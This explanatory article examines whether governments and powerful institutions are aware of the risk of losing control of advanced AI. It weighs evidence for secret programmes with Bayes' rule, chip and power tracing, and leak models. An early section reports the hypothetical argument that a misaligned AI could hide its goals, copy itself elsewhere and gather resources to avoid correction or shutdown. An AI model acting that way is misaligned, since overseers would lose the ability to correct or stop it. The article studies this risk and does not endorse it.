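# Are governments and powerful institutions aware of AI risk, openly or in secret?

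## The question and what counts as awareness

Since at least 2013, people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have argued about whether those in power share the worry. They usually write of "elites", meaning the people whose decisions direct states, armies, large firms or large sums of money. The usual complaint is that elites are not visibly attending to AI risk, at least not on the scale the danger would warrant, so they either ignore it or attend to it in secret.

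The premise has weakened since 2013. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both expect developers to assess the risk of losing human control over AI systems. The inference also leaves out officials who worry but keep quiet without anyone having organised the silence. The larger problem is that "attend" is too broad. A defence ministry that buys AI for its drones attends to AI, and a police force that hunts for AI-made fraud attends to a danger from AI, but neither need have considered the risk the complaint is about. "AI risk" here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, above all through loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions do serious harm.

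### Why anyone fears loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The boundary is vague because it depends on which humans and which tasks are used for comparison. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, though some officials in 2026 use the word for advanced AI in general.

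Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in a situation unlike its training. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the argument that worried people usually build on ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It begins with the claim that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour earns money and partly because training may produce it unintentionally. If such a system's goal differs a little from what people want, the argument goes, people will try to correct the system or turn it off, which would get in the way of almost any goal. A system able to foresee this has a reason, even without malice or consciousness, to hide the mismatch, copy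 itself elsewhere, or gather money and computing power before anyone intervenes.

Each step is open to doubt, and Grace wrote the outline to list its weaknesses. A system might be very useful without pursuing anything beyond its task, and a small error in its goals might do only small harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss-of-control scenarios as weakly plausible and treats that as grounds for continued monitoring. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave societies exposed, so an official could read all of this carefully and still do very little.

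Official definitions of loss of control differ, too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. In the EU code, the term covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses it only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, compared more definitions and found that some include failures of present systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. So a ministry that reports work on loss of control may be referring to failures of present systems, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction.

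### Aware of what, and how far

An official can be aware that AI is powerful, that people can misuse it, or that humans could lose control of it, without being aware of the other two. Government mandates also differ in which of these risks they cover. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its remit, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works mainly on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those risks come mostly from people misusing AI.

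Someone can be very aware of AI's power without recognizing the risk of losing control of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) opens with the strategic advantage that superintelligence might give whoever builds and controls it, and with the exposure of American laboratories to Chinese espionage and sabotage. It also cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A senator could agree with that whole opening without having considered that the finished system might resist its owners.

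Awareness also comes in degrees. A person can hear of an idea, then believe it, then act on it. Policymakers often seem to have heard of loss of control without believing it is a real risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a policy world that often treats the subject as close to science fiction.

The step from belief to action is harder to see from outside. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* describes a similar ambiguity among philosophers. When one of them dismisses AI risk, it is usually unclear whether he thinks the probability is negligible or that people should ignore it even though it isn't. The ambiguity is worse with ministers, because they also have budgets and rivals to consider. In a forum discussion titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one reply concluded that "the government hasn't a clue", because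 anyone who grasped the situation would already have nationalised the AI laboratories or banned their work. That inference holds only if belief reliably produces drastic action. An official might believe in the danger but think that she lacks the authority to act, or that a ban at home would give the lead to a less careful country.

A hypothetical deputy defence minister has read every briefing on Chinese chip production, thinks AI will decide the next war, and has moved a tenth of her budget into it. She has heard about AI's power, believes in it and has acted on it. She also believes that a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but she has done nothing about it because biosecurity belongs to another ministry. She has never heard the idea that an AI system might resist correction, and she takes "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents such as a drone hitting the wrong house. A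 newspaper could fairly call her one of the most AI-aware people in the government. If her files leaked, they would show that a senior official was secretly giving AI a lot of attention and money, but they would be almost no evidence that her government fears losing control of it.

### The argument since 2013

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in California that studied how to make superhuman AI safe. That year, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, he asked whether elite decision-makers could be trusted to handle the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people like his colleagues. He was concerned that clever people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and that many who had thought AI imminent had not taken safety very seriously. He also noted that elites had mishandled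 the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and that AI might arrive suddenly, with little time to prepare.

Against this he set an argument for hope. Its basic structure came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, and Muehlhauser presented it without endorsing it:

1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did about asteroids.
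2. Visible signals will probably precede it, since machine performance in vision, speech and games has mostly climbed smoothly.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, things will go well, because leaders can find the best experts by simple markers such as Nobel prizes, and because early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser was not much comforted. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite ample warning, put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals at more than 10%, and expected whatever measures elites took to fall short. A commenter disputed a supporting claim, that selfishness would favour caution about AI more than it does about climate change. The commenter pointed out that whoever is cautious bears the costs of caution, while everyone bears the penalty for recklessness, which is the same problem as with climate change.

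His follow-up of 15 June 2013, *Elites and AI*, gave his own answer, "probably not", and collected other people's opinions. He warned that the sample didn't represent any particular group and was made up of quotations he and two interns had happened to find. Among the optimists, Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, observed that states had used only two nuclear weapons in war although more than 10,000 existed, and that a catastrophe threatening everyone alive will motivate even people who don't care about the distant future. Paul Christiano, who later became a leading researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and governments and researchers to then grow more concerned about safety. He also thought that each control problem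 would follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so people would have had practice.

The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that steady progress might still end with some AI escaping its restraints, and that a last-minute effort by mainstream elites would probably come too late. The economist James Miller gave the gloomiest account. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly lowers the chance of disaster. But if one side expects the other to go slowly, it gains by going fast, and if it expects the other to go fast, it doesn't want to lose the race. Both may therefore race even if they understand the danger and want an agreement. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied briefly that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why. If Miller is even partly right, a government's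 lack of visible caution is poor evidence that it is unaware of the risk.

These arguments were about how elites would behave later. During the Covid pandemic, Ozzie Gooen's Effective Altruism Forum post *Why don't governments seem to mind* asked why governments weren't already reacting to the several companies openly trying to build AGI. He wrote that a firm would surely draw attention if it announced a private nuclear arsenal or a tool able to break into any computer on the planet, but AGI drew "crickets". He thought obscurity no longer explained this, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both spoken about the subject. He guessed that governments saw the companies' claims as overconfident marketing, and added that official indifference can end quickly, particularly in the United States.

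The most useful reply questioned whether governments' indifference to AGI needed explaining. Governments had also shown little excitement about plans to settle Mars, replace state currencies or produce nearly free fusion power, and little urgency about preparing for the next pandemic. On that view, governments normally respond this way to large, unproven technological claims, so their indifference to AGI needs no hidden cause. Another commenter suggested that governments might have secret projects or spies in the companies, and asked what an outsider would expect to see if they did. Gooen himself worried mostly that an AGI company might seize power, though he also mentioned failures of control.

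In late 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about AI had relied on a false premise, which he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. He cited the order, a British summit on AI safety, hearings in Congress, an open letter calling for a pause and a statement by leading scientists on the risk of extinction. These had come while AI was still fairly harmless, and their timing suggested to him that impressive new language models had prompted them more than any campaign had. He traced the old assumption to a scenario in which a small team invents a self-improving AI in a basement and the world changes within weeks. If capabilities instead grow publicly over years, he argued, governments will regulate AI by default, as they do other frightening technologies. He gave a 60–90% probability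 that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

Barnett's evidence weighs against total inattention and supports Shulman's premise about visible signals. It gives much weaker support to the claim that attention will be adequate. Barnett conceded this, saying that legislators might pass sloppy rules and that the technical problem might be too hard for any ordinary regulation to handle.

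Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought regulation would miss the point. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the American government would "wake from its slumber" and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when almost nobody in authority took Covid seriously in late February, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a few more leaps in AI capability and perhaps a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons. In his view, the government would not need to nationalise the AI companies and could work with them roughly as the Pentagon works with Boeing.

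Aschenbrenner held in 2024 that hidden government work had yet to begin, though people sometimes read him as a witness to it. His reasons for expecting it mostly concern power: military advantage, Chinese theft of models, and the prospect of a chief executive with the equivalent of a private nuclear arsenal. Another reason was that he thought startups unfit to handle the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepted his premises about the technology but denied that a government takeover follows. Tabarrok argued that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these things and keep secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. If AGI works like electricity, the state will be an eager customer. One commenter replied that AGI, unlike electricity, has a choke point in the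 enormous cluster of chips needed for training.

The comments under *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* also include a strong version of the secret view. One commenter put the probability that the AGI effort had already become a Manhattan Project above 0.999999, and called it "beyond naive" to suppose that the government, the military and the intelligence agencies had missed the news about AGI. A sceptic replied that top researchers had not visibly left public work, and that members of Congress, judging by their hearings, were meeting these ideas for the first time and getting many of them wrong. The first commenter answered that few in Congress had known about the atomic bomb either, and that the scientists would not need to disappear if their "private" companies already served a larger government effort. The sceptic still thought every sign pointed the other way, but conceded that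 a former director of the National Security Agency joining OpenAI's board might mark the beginning of government involvement, and that outsiders could not know.

If researchers disappearing is a sign of a secret project, but their staying at their desks is compatible with one too, then their staying is at most weak evidence against it. The first writer's near-certainty therefore rested on something else, the thought that AGI would be too great a prize for a state to overlook. That is again a point about AI's power, and the two writers could settle their disagreement without learning whether anyone in government fears losing control of AGI. A popular version of the same belief appears in *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, whose author had met people outside the field who thought that the American government ("USG") probably had secret models better than any company's.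 The replies were dismissive, and the longest argued that computing power on that scale is hard to hide and that the necessary talent is hard to get.

### Four hypotheses

Sorted by what they imply about loss of control in particular, these positions come down to four hypotheses about any given institution.

*Inattention* means that the institution does not take loss of control seriously, whether its people have never heard of the idea or have heard of it and dismissed it. An inattentive institution may still spend enormous sums on AI and work hard to prevent misuse.

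*Open awareness* means that an institution says publicly that it takes loss of control seriously. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* assumes something close to this, counting "even some governments" among those who treat AI risk as serious, and concludes that the problem is no longer neglected. But an institution can say publicly that it takes the problem seriously without spending money on it.

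*Private concern* means that individuals inside the institution are worried but do not say so in public, and nobody has organised any concealment. The motive can simply be embarrassment. In the discussion of Gooen's post, someone suggested that officials might not want to admit to believing in fusion power because it has a long record of failure and they would look stupid if it failed again. Officials have the same reason to keep quiet about a subject that policy circles place near science fiction.

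*Secret awareness* means that the institution takes loss of control seriously and deliberately hides that view, or the work that follows from it. It can take two forms. A watching group is a few officials or analysts who follow the subject in secret and build nothing. It would cost little, and *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that informal monitoring and steering of AGI companies would be relatively easy for a government and could grow as AGI drew nearer. A secret programme is a large hidden effort, with staff, money and computers, to build advanced AI or to make it safe. A programme to build advanced AI counts as secret awareness only if the people running it also fear losing control of what they build.

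The four can be true at the same time, and often must be. One ministry may publish reports on loss of control while another has never heard of it, and a legislature may go from inattention to open awareness within a year.

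## How to judge attention that cannot be seen

Arguments about secret government attention to AI often stall when one person says that nobody has found any sign of it and the other answers that this is because it is secret. The lack of signs is evidence against such attention only to the extent that it would have left traces and somebody was in a position to notice them. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that it holds no car, but if she sees no spider, she has learned almost nothing about whether it holds spiders, because they are easy to miss.

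Secret awareness, one of the four hypotheses about an institution, could mean a secret programme or a small group that only watches AI risk. A programme would probably leave signs that outsiders could notice, while a watching group could easily leave none. Finding no signs is therefore stronger evidence against a programme than against a watching group.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. To compare two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after seeing some evidence E, one writes:

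P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H₁) is the probability of seeing the evidence if H₁ is true. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, on the left.

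Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a theory is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. People often miss this when they say that something "fits" a theory. A defence ministry's silence about loss of control is about as likely if the ministry is secretly aware of the risk as if it has never heard of it, so the silence favours neither explanation. A well-known AI researcher is somewhat more likely to stop publishing if there is a secret programme, but researchers also stop because they have founded a company or because their employer wants to keep its methods from competitors. The ratio is therefore above 1, but probably not by much.

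### The traces a programme would leave

A secret programme would need many things that outsiders supply or at least notice. The likely traces are researchers leaving public work, a halt in publication on some line of research, large chip purchases, heavy electricity use, unusual budget lines, supplier contracts, and leaks.

Much of the thinking about how to find such traces comes from people who design international AI agreements, because an agreement does little good if a signatory can cheat in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies look for hidden AI projects much as they have looked for hidden weapons programmes, with informers and intercepted signals. Financial records might reveal hiring or chip rentals, and investigators could interview researchers and the people close to them. The proposals include sting operations, in which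 agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts. People who follow the subject through newspapers and forums have none of these tools, so a foreign intelligence service may know of a programme that has left no public trace.

Chips are probably the best-documented trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for a large hidden programme. But a government could hardly avoid the market by making its own chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates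 almost all advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

Power use can also reveal the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that AI developers commonly use as a yardstick) draw about 130 megawatts, enough for a power-grid analyst to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify* also points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could perhaps use them to power a hidden data centre off the grid. The work chips do per watt also grows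 about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, a computation that needs 130 megawatts now would need about 12 in five years, close to the size at which satellites might miss a data centre.

Budget lines and contracts are easier to disguise. A finance ministry can fold the money into a larger secret total, and a supplier can sign for "high-performance computing" without learning its purpose. The simplest disguise may be to rent capacity in a company's existing data centre, since satellite images would show only a building that everyone already knew about. The forum commenter who was nearly certain of a hidden Manhattan Project had something like this in mind. Renting would remove most of the physical traces, but some of the company's staff would then know about the project.

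Even when someone detects a possible sign of secret activity, it may be inconclusive. In 1979 an American satellite detected a flash that may have come from a nuclear test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) still describes the evidence about this "Vela incident" as mixed.

A group that only monitored AI would leave hardly any such evidence. Six analysts with security clearances could read public papers on their existing salaries and office computers, and write memos for a few superiors. They would buy no chips, sign no contracts and hire no famous researchers away from universities. A colleague might notice that one of them often attended AI conferences. The group's existence could still leak, but the press would have little reason to report that some analysts were reading about AI.

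### A worked example

Suppose a government says nothing in public about loss of control, and an attentive outsider has looked for secret work on it for ten years and found no trace. The numbers below are illustrative, and they leave out officials who worry privately, whose silence would look much like that of a group watching the risk.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of no trace in ten years | Product | Probability after |
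|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attending | 60% | 1 | 0.600 | 63% |
| Watching group | 35% | 0.98 | 0.343 | 36% |
| Secret programme | 5% | 0.2 | 0.010 | 1% |

The products add up to 0.953, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The odds of a programme relative to nobody attending start at 1 to 12, and the likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers them to 1 to 60. The odds of a watching group start at 7 to 12, and its ratio of 0.98 barely changes them. The group's probability rises a little because it gains some of the probability that the programme loses.

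Silence is therefore strong evidence against a programme but very weak evidence against a watching group. Someone who found a watching group plausible at the start should still find it plausible after ten years of silence, and anyone who finds it implausible needs another reason.

The final probability of a hidden programme depends on both its prior probability and its chance of leaving no trace. Someone who starts at 30% and splits the rest equally between the other two hypotheses ends at 8%. The forum commenter who put the probability of a hidden Manhattan Project above 0.999999 would need about nine independent observations of this strength to reach even odds. If a programme could hide so well inside existing companies that its chance of leaving no trace was 0.8, the original 5% would fall only to 4%.

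Nuclear weapons offer a rough check on whether 0.2 is reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models whether a secret weapons program would go undetected, cites International Atomic Energy Agency assessments that put the chance of detection at about 90%. That would correspond to 0.1 in the table. But the agency has trained inspectors with a legal right to enter declared sites, and nobody has that right over AI. An outsider with an internet connection would probably miss more, so 0.2 may well be too low for her.

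Silence is weaker evidence against a newer programme, which would have had less time to leave a trace. If the chance of a trace is the same every year, a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for ten years of silence implies a chance of about 15% a year. One quiet year then gives a ratio of 0.85, and three give 0.62. Silence since 2016 is therefore fairly strong evidence against a programme that began in 2016, but very weak evidence against one that began last spring.

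### How long insiders keep quiet

"Someone would have talked" is the usual reply to any claim about a large secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on it, mostly in order to argue against beliefs such as a faked moon landing. For a constant number of insiders his formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the probability that the secret comes out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret that year. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate, and the exponential converts it into the probability of exposure within t years,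 much as in radioactive decay.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American secrets that were exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee experiment, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each case he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that exposure was at least 50% likely by then. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave the lowest value, about four in a million per person per year (4.09 × 10⁻⁶). He used this value because it is the most favorable to people keeping a secret. The FBI case gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about sixty times as much.

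Applying the formula with both values to groups of different sizes gives these probabilities of exposure:

| Insiders | Years | With p from PRISM | With p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 63% | 95% |

A watching group of fifty looks fairly safe from leaks with either value of p, and the worked example's 2% chance of a trace lies between the two resulting figures. For a programme, the answer depends almost entirely on which scandal supplies p. With the PRISM value, 5,000 people would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a leak. To bring the chance of no trace down to the worked example's 0.2, chips, electricity, contracts and missing researchers would together need about a 75% chance of revealing the programme. If those are easy to hide, silence is much weaker evidence against a programme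 than the example suggests.

The formula also caps the yearly leak rate at one, however many people know, because Grimes uses the chance of at least one leak in a year instead of the expected number of leaks. This makes almost no difference for small groups. For 100,000 people over three years, using the expected number would raise the first figure from 63% to about 71%, and the other to nearly 100%.

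A different error attracted more attention when the paper appeared. Grimes had also drawn curves for groups that shrink as members die, which showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that this can't happen, because a secret can't be hidden again once it has been exposed. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation within weeks in *Correction*. The version for a constant number of insiders did not change.

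The main objection is that Grimes estimated p from secrets that came out, and Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the ones that did not. If for every secret like PRISM there were nine others of the same size that stayed hidden just as long, the chance of exposure within six years would be 10% instead of 50%, and p would be about a seventh of Grimes's value. The chance of exposure for a secret shared by 10,000 people over five years would then drop from 18% to 3%.

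Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may bias p upwards, but answers that his other choices push it down by more. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, shows how large that downward effect could be, although he meant it as a criticism. The PRISM estimate counts the agency's entire staff of 30,000, including janitors, when the number who knew may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p is a hundred times higher. The two errors push p in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused essentially the same p, so it adds no new evidence on how often people talk.

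*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* accepts that the public would not know of a sufficiently well-kept weapons programme, but offers reasons to think that there have been few. A weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it, and a new leader may have reasons to reveal a predecessor's secret programme. The argument about new leaders also applies to AI, but the one about deterrence applies only to AI as a weapon. A government secretly studying how it might lose control of its own AI systems would not deter an enemy by revealing that research.

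Hagen adds that a leak may change nothing. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. But the surveillance became an accepted fact only when Snowden brought documents. Someone who wrote on a forum tomorrow that she had worked on a secret government AGI project would probably get a few sarcastic replies. So after ten quiet years, an outsider knows only that no leak has been believable enough to gain wide acceptance.

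Secrecy inside the institution also keeps N low. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, notes that a conspiracy can employ many people of whom only a few know its aim. In a programme of 5,000, the electricians and most of the engineers might think they were building an ordinary military data centre. If only fifty people knew its real purpose, the first row of the table would apply. But internal secrecy does not hide the programme's use of electricity and chips, so physical traces deserve more weight than the argument that "someone would have talked".

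### Agencies that look incompetent on purpose

All of this assumes that the people keeping the secret are about as able as they seem. Some writers on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, have questioned that assumption. They argue that a capable intelligence service would be happy to look incompetent, because rivals would then underestimate it. Governments' visible blunders would therefore be no reason to doubt that a small, able circle inside them follows AI closely. The idea's main defender first called this circle "hypercompetent", but later regretted the word. In the defender's version, the circle does not need to stage the blunders. It keeps its few trusted people close, to protect them from foreign infiltration, and lets the rest of the bureaucracy remain wasteful.

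The worry behind this has some basis. *Paranoia*, an essay on reasoning among capable adversaries, admits that nobody has a clear method for cases where clever opponents predict how you will examine the evidence and arrange it accordingly.

Under Bayes' rule, a public failure is still evidence of hidden brilliance only if secretly brilliant agencies are more likely to fail publicly than ordinary ones. Suppose, again only for illustration, that nine out of ten ordinary agencies suffer a humiliating public failure in a given decade, but only six out of ten secretly brilliant ones do. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds and counts mildly against brilliance. If the brilliant agencies fake failures exactly as often as ordinary ones really commit them, the ratio is 1 and a failure is not evidence either way. If they fail more often than ordinary ones, a decade without failures would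 count against brilliance, and it is hard to imagine the theory's supporters accepting that.

Critics on the forum offered several observations as evidence against the idea that governments only pretend to be incompetent. American commanders in Afghanistan had accepted false reports from their subordinates about how well they were training the Afghan army. The software company Palantir had to sue the Army over procurement. Snowden escaped to Russia. These cases differ in how much a government would have to sacrifice to fake them. An agency could easily stage a clumsy press conference, but no sane government would lose a long war to seem harmless.

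The defender replied that a lawsuit like Palantir's, together with the military's wasteful contracts, was very strong evidence against a "hypercompetent" circle and somewhat strong evidence against a merely competent one. Such evidence can therefore count heavily against the strong version of the theory, but the weaker version is harder to refute because it predicts less. If the able circle is small, stays hidden and leaves most of the government alone, nearly everything an outsider can see would look the same without it. The defender admitted that falsifiability was a problem. A theory like that can remain as probable as it was at the start, but the blunders it explains away can't make it more probable.

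Internal documents would be a better test, since an agency has little reason to feign confusion in files it expects no outsider to read. Brookings' *The Highly Competent NSA* observes that critics tend to accuse intelligence agencies of either ineptitude or bad intentions, and that the two charges are in tension. Snowden's leak gave some support to both. The files revealed surveillance on a scale the public had not known about, and the agency had failed to stop one contractor from taking them.

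Ability also doesn't imply concern about AI. The defender of the hidden circle expected its members to be so wary of information warfare that they would, at least at first, take talk of a godlike machine for a ploy. A brilliant secret elite could therefore overlook the risk of losing control of AI. In a related thread, somebody thought it would be surprising if nobody in powerful organisations had grasped the danger. A commenter replied by citing the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which private donors set up in 2001 because, the commenter said, nobody else was dealing with poorly guarded Russian nuclear weapons. But the American government had been openly paying to secure those weapons since the early 1990s, which shows that outsiders can miss an institution's attention to a problem even when no one is hiding it.

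### What public statements are worth

Officials talk about AI in public, but their statements alone don't show how aware they are of its risks, because they have reasons both to play a danger down and to play it up.

A minister who says that humans might lose control of AI will be asked what she is doing about it. She may also frighten investors, annoy companies that her government wants to attract, and be mocked for the rest of her career. If her government is working on the problem in secret, she has to protect that secret too. But an agency that wants a bigger budget benefits if the threat seems bigger, and so does a politician who wants new powers. Company executives have mixed motives. Warning that a product could end the world may invite regulation, but it also advertises how powerful the product is, and a large company may prefer strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to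 follow.

Claims about other countries need the same care. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that states have incentives to spread misinformation about secret nuclear weapons activities, both their own and other states'. A defence ministry that wants money for its own AI project gains from believing, or claiming to believe, that a rival is far ahead. It might also benefit from a rumour about its own secret programme, if the rumour makes the rival more cautious.

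Public statements are weak evidence of what officials believe. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of officials who take loss of control seriously say so in public, and that 15% of those who don't take it seriously also say so, to win funding or publicity. A public warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If there was a 20% chance that an official took the risk seriously, a warning raises it to 33%. If she says nothing, the ratio is 70/85, and the chance falls only to 17%. A flat denial that a secret programme exists is even weaker evidence, because officials would issue one whether or not the programme existed.

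A statement deserves more weight when it hurts the speaker's own case, because people seldom say such things without believing them. An example is a general who asks for money to build autonomous weapons and volunteers that his own side might lose control of them. A detailed statement also deserves more weight. An official who can explain the difference between an AI that a terrorist misuses and an AI that resists correction has at least understood the idea, which a general speech about "AI risks" does not show. A private memo that becomes public years later is better evidence than either, because its writer was not trying to impress voters.

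Counting statements can mislead, though. If ten governments sign a declaration that mentions loss of control, their signatures are not independent evidence. A few diplomats may have drafted the sentence, and some governments may have signed because refusing would have been awkward. Doubling the odds for each signature, which multiplies them by 1,024, would therefore be a mistake. The declaration might deserve a factor of 3 or 4 for the governments that fought to include the sentence, and close to 1 for those that merely accepted it.

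## Earlier government secrets that came to light

Some government files about secret work on new technologies are now public, because archives released them or somebody leaked them. The secrets range in size from the atomic bomb project, which employed tens of thousands of people, to a discovery in cryptography that three employees of a British agency made with little more than pen and paper. The files are useful for testing the idea that a large programme leaves traces while a small group may leave none.

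### A physicist reads the journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the most famous inference from silence. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, he served in the air force and followed uranium research when he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly printed articles on the subject before the war, had stopped. He concluded that the work had become a military secret and that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. He wrote to leading physicists and officials about it. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

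Flyorov was right, but uranium papers could have disappeared from American journals for innocent reasons. Nuclear research in his own country had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to war work, and American physicists might have been busy with radar. However, *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of one Leningrad institute's part in the Soviet bomb, dates the disappearance of open uranium papers to the middle of 1940. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, so war work alone could hardly explain why a single exciting topic vanished from its journals.

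Even so, the missing papers showed that experts thought the subject dangerous but revealed little about how far anyone had got. American physicists began withholding their papers in 1940, by agreement among themselves, when their government was funding only a little uranium research. The Army did not set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which built the bomb, until August 1942, four months after Flyorov's letter to Stalin.

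The same reasoning could have failed if applied to the Soviet Union. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton published a series of papers on chain reactions in uranium between 1939 and 1941. Dyakov and Gurevich report that the first half of one review came out in 1941. The second half, which contained a sound estimate of the critical mass (the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction), went to the same journal that year but wasn't published until 1983. An American who noticed the missing half and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred that the Soviets had a bomb programme in 1941, when they didn't.

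Flyorov's letter probably changed little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Dyakov and Gurevich write that nobody knows what became of the originals of his letters to the government. One letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science on the State Defence Committee. Kaftanov already understood the subject because he had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered.

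### What the Soviet state knew

Soviet spies had better evidence than Flyorov, and had it earlier. Dyakov and Gurevich report that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had the text of one of the two reports by Britain's MAUD Committee, which had studied whether an atomic bomb was feasible and recommended work on one. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also date the first intelligence about British and American efforts to shortly after the German invasion. The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* credits Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Allied plans, in early 1942.

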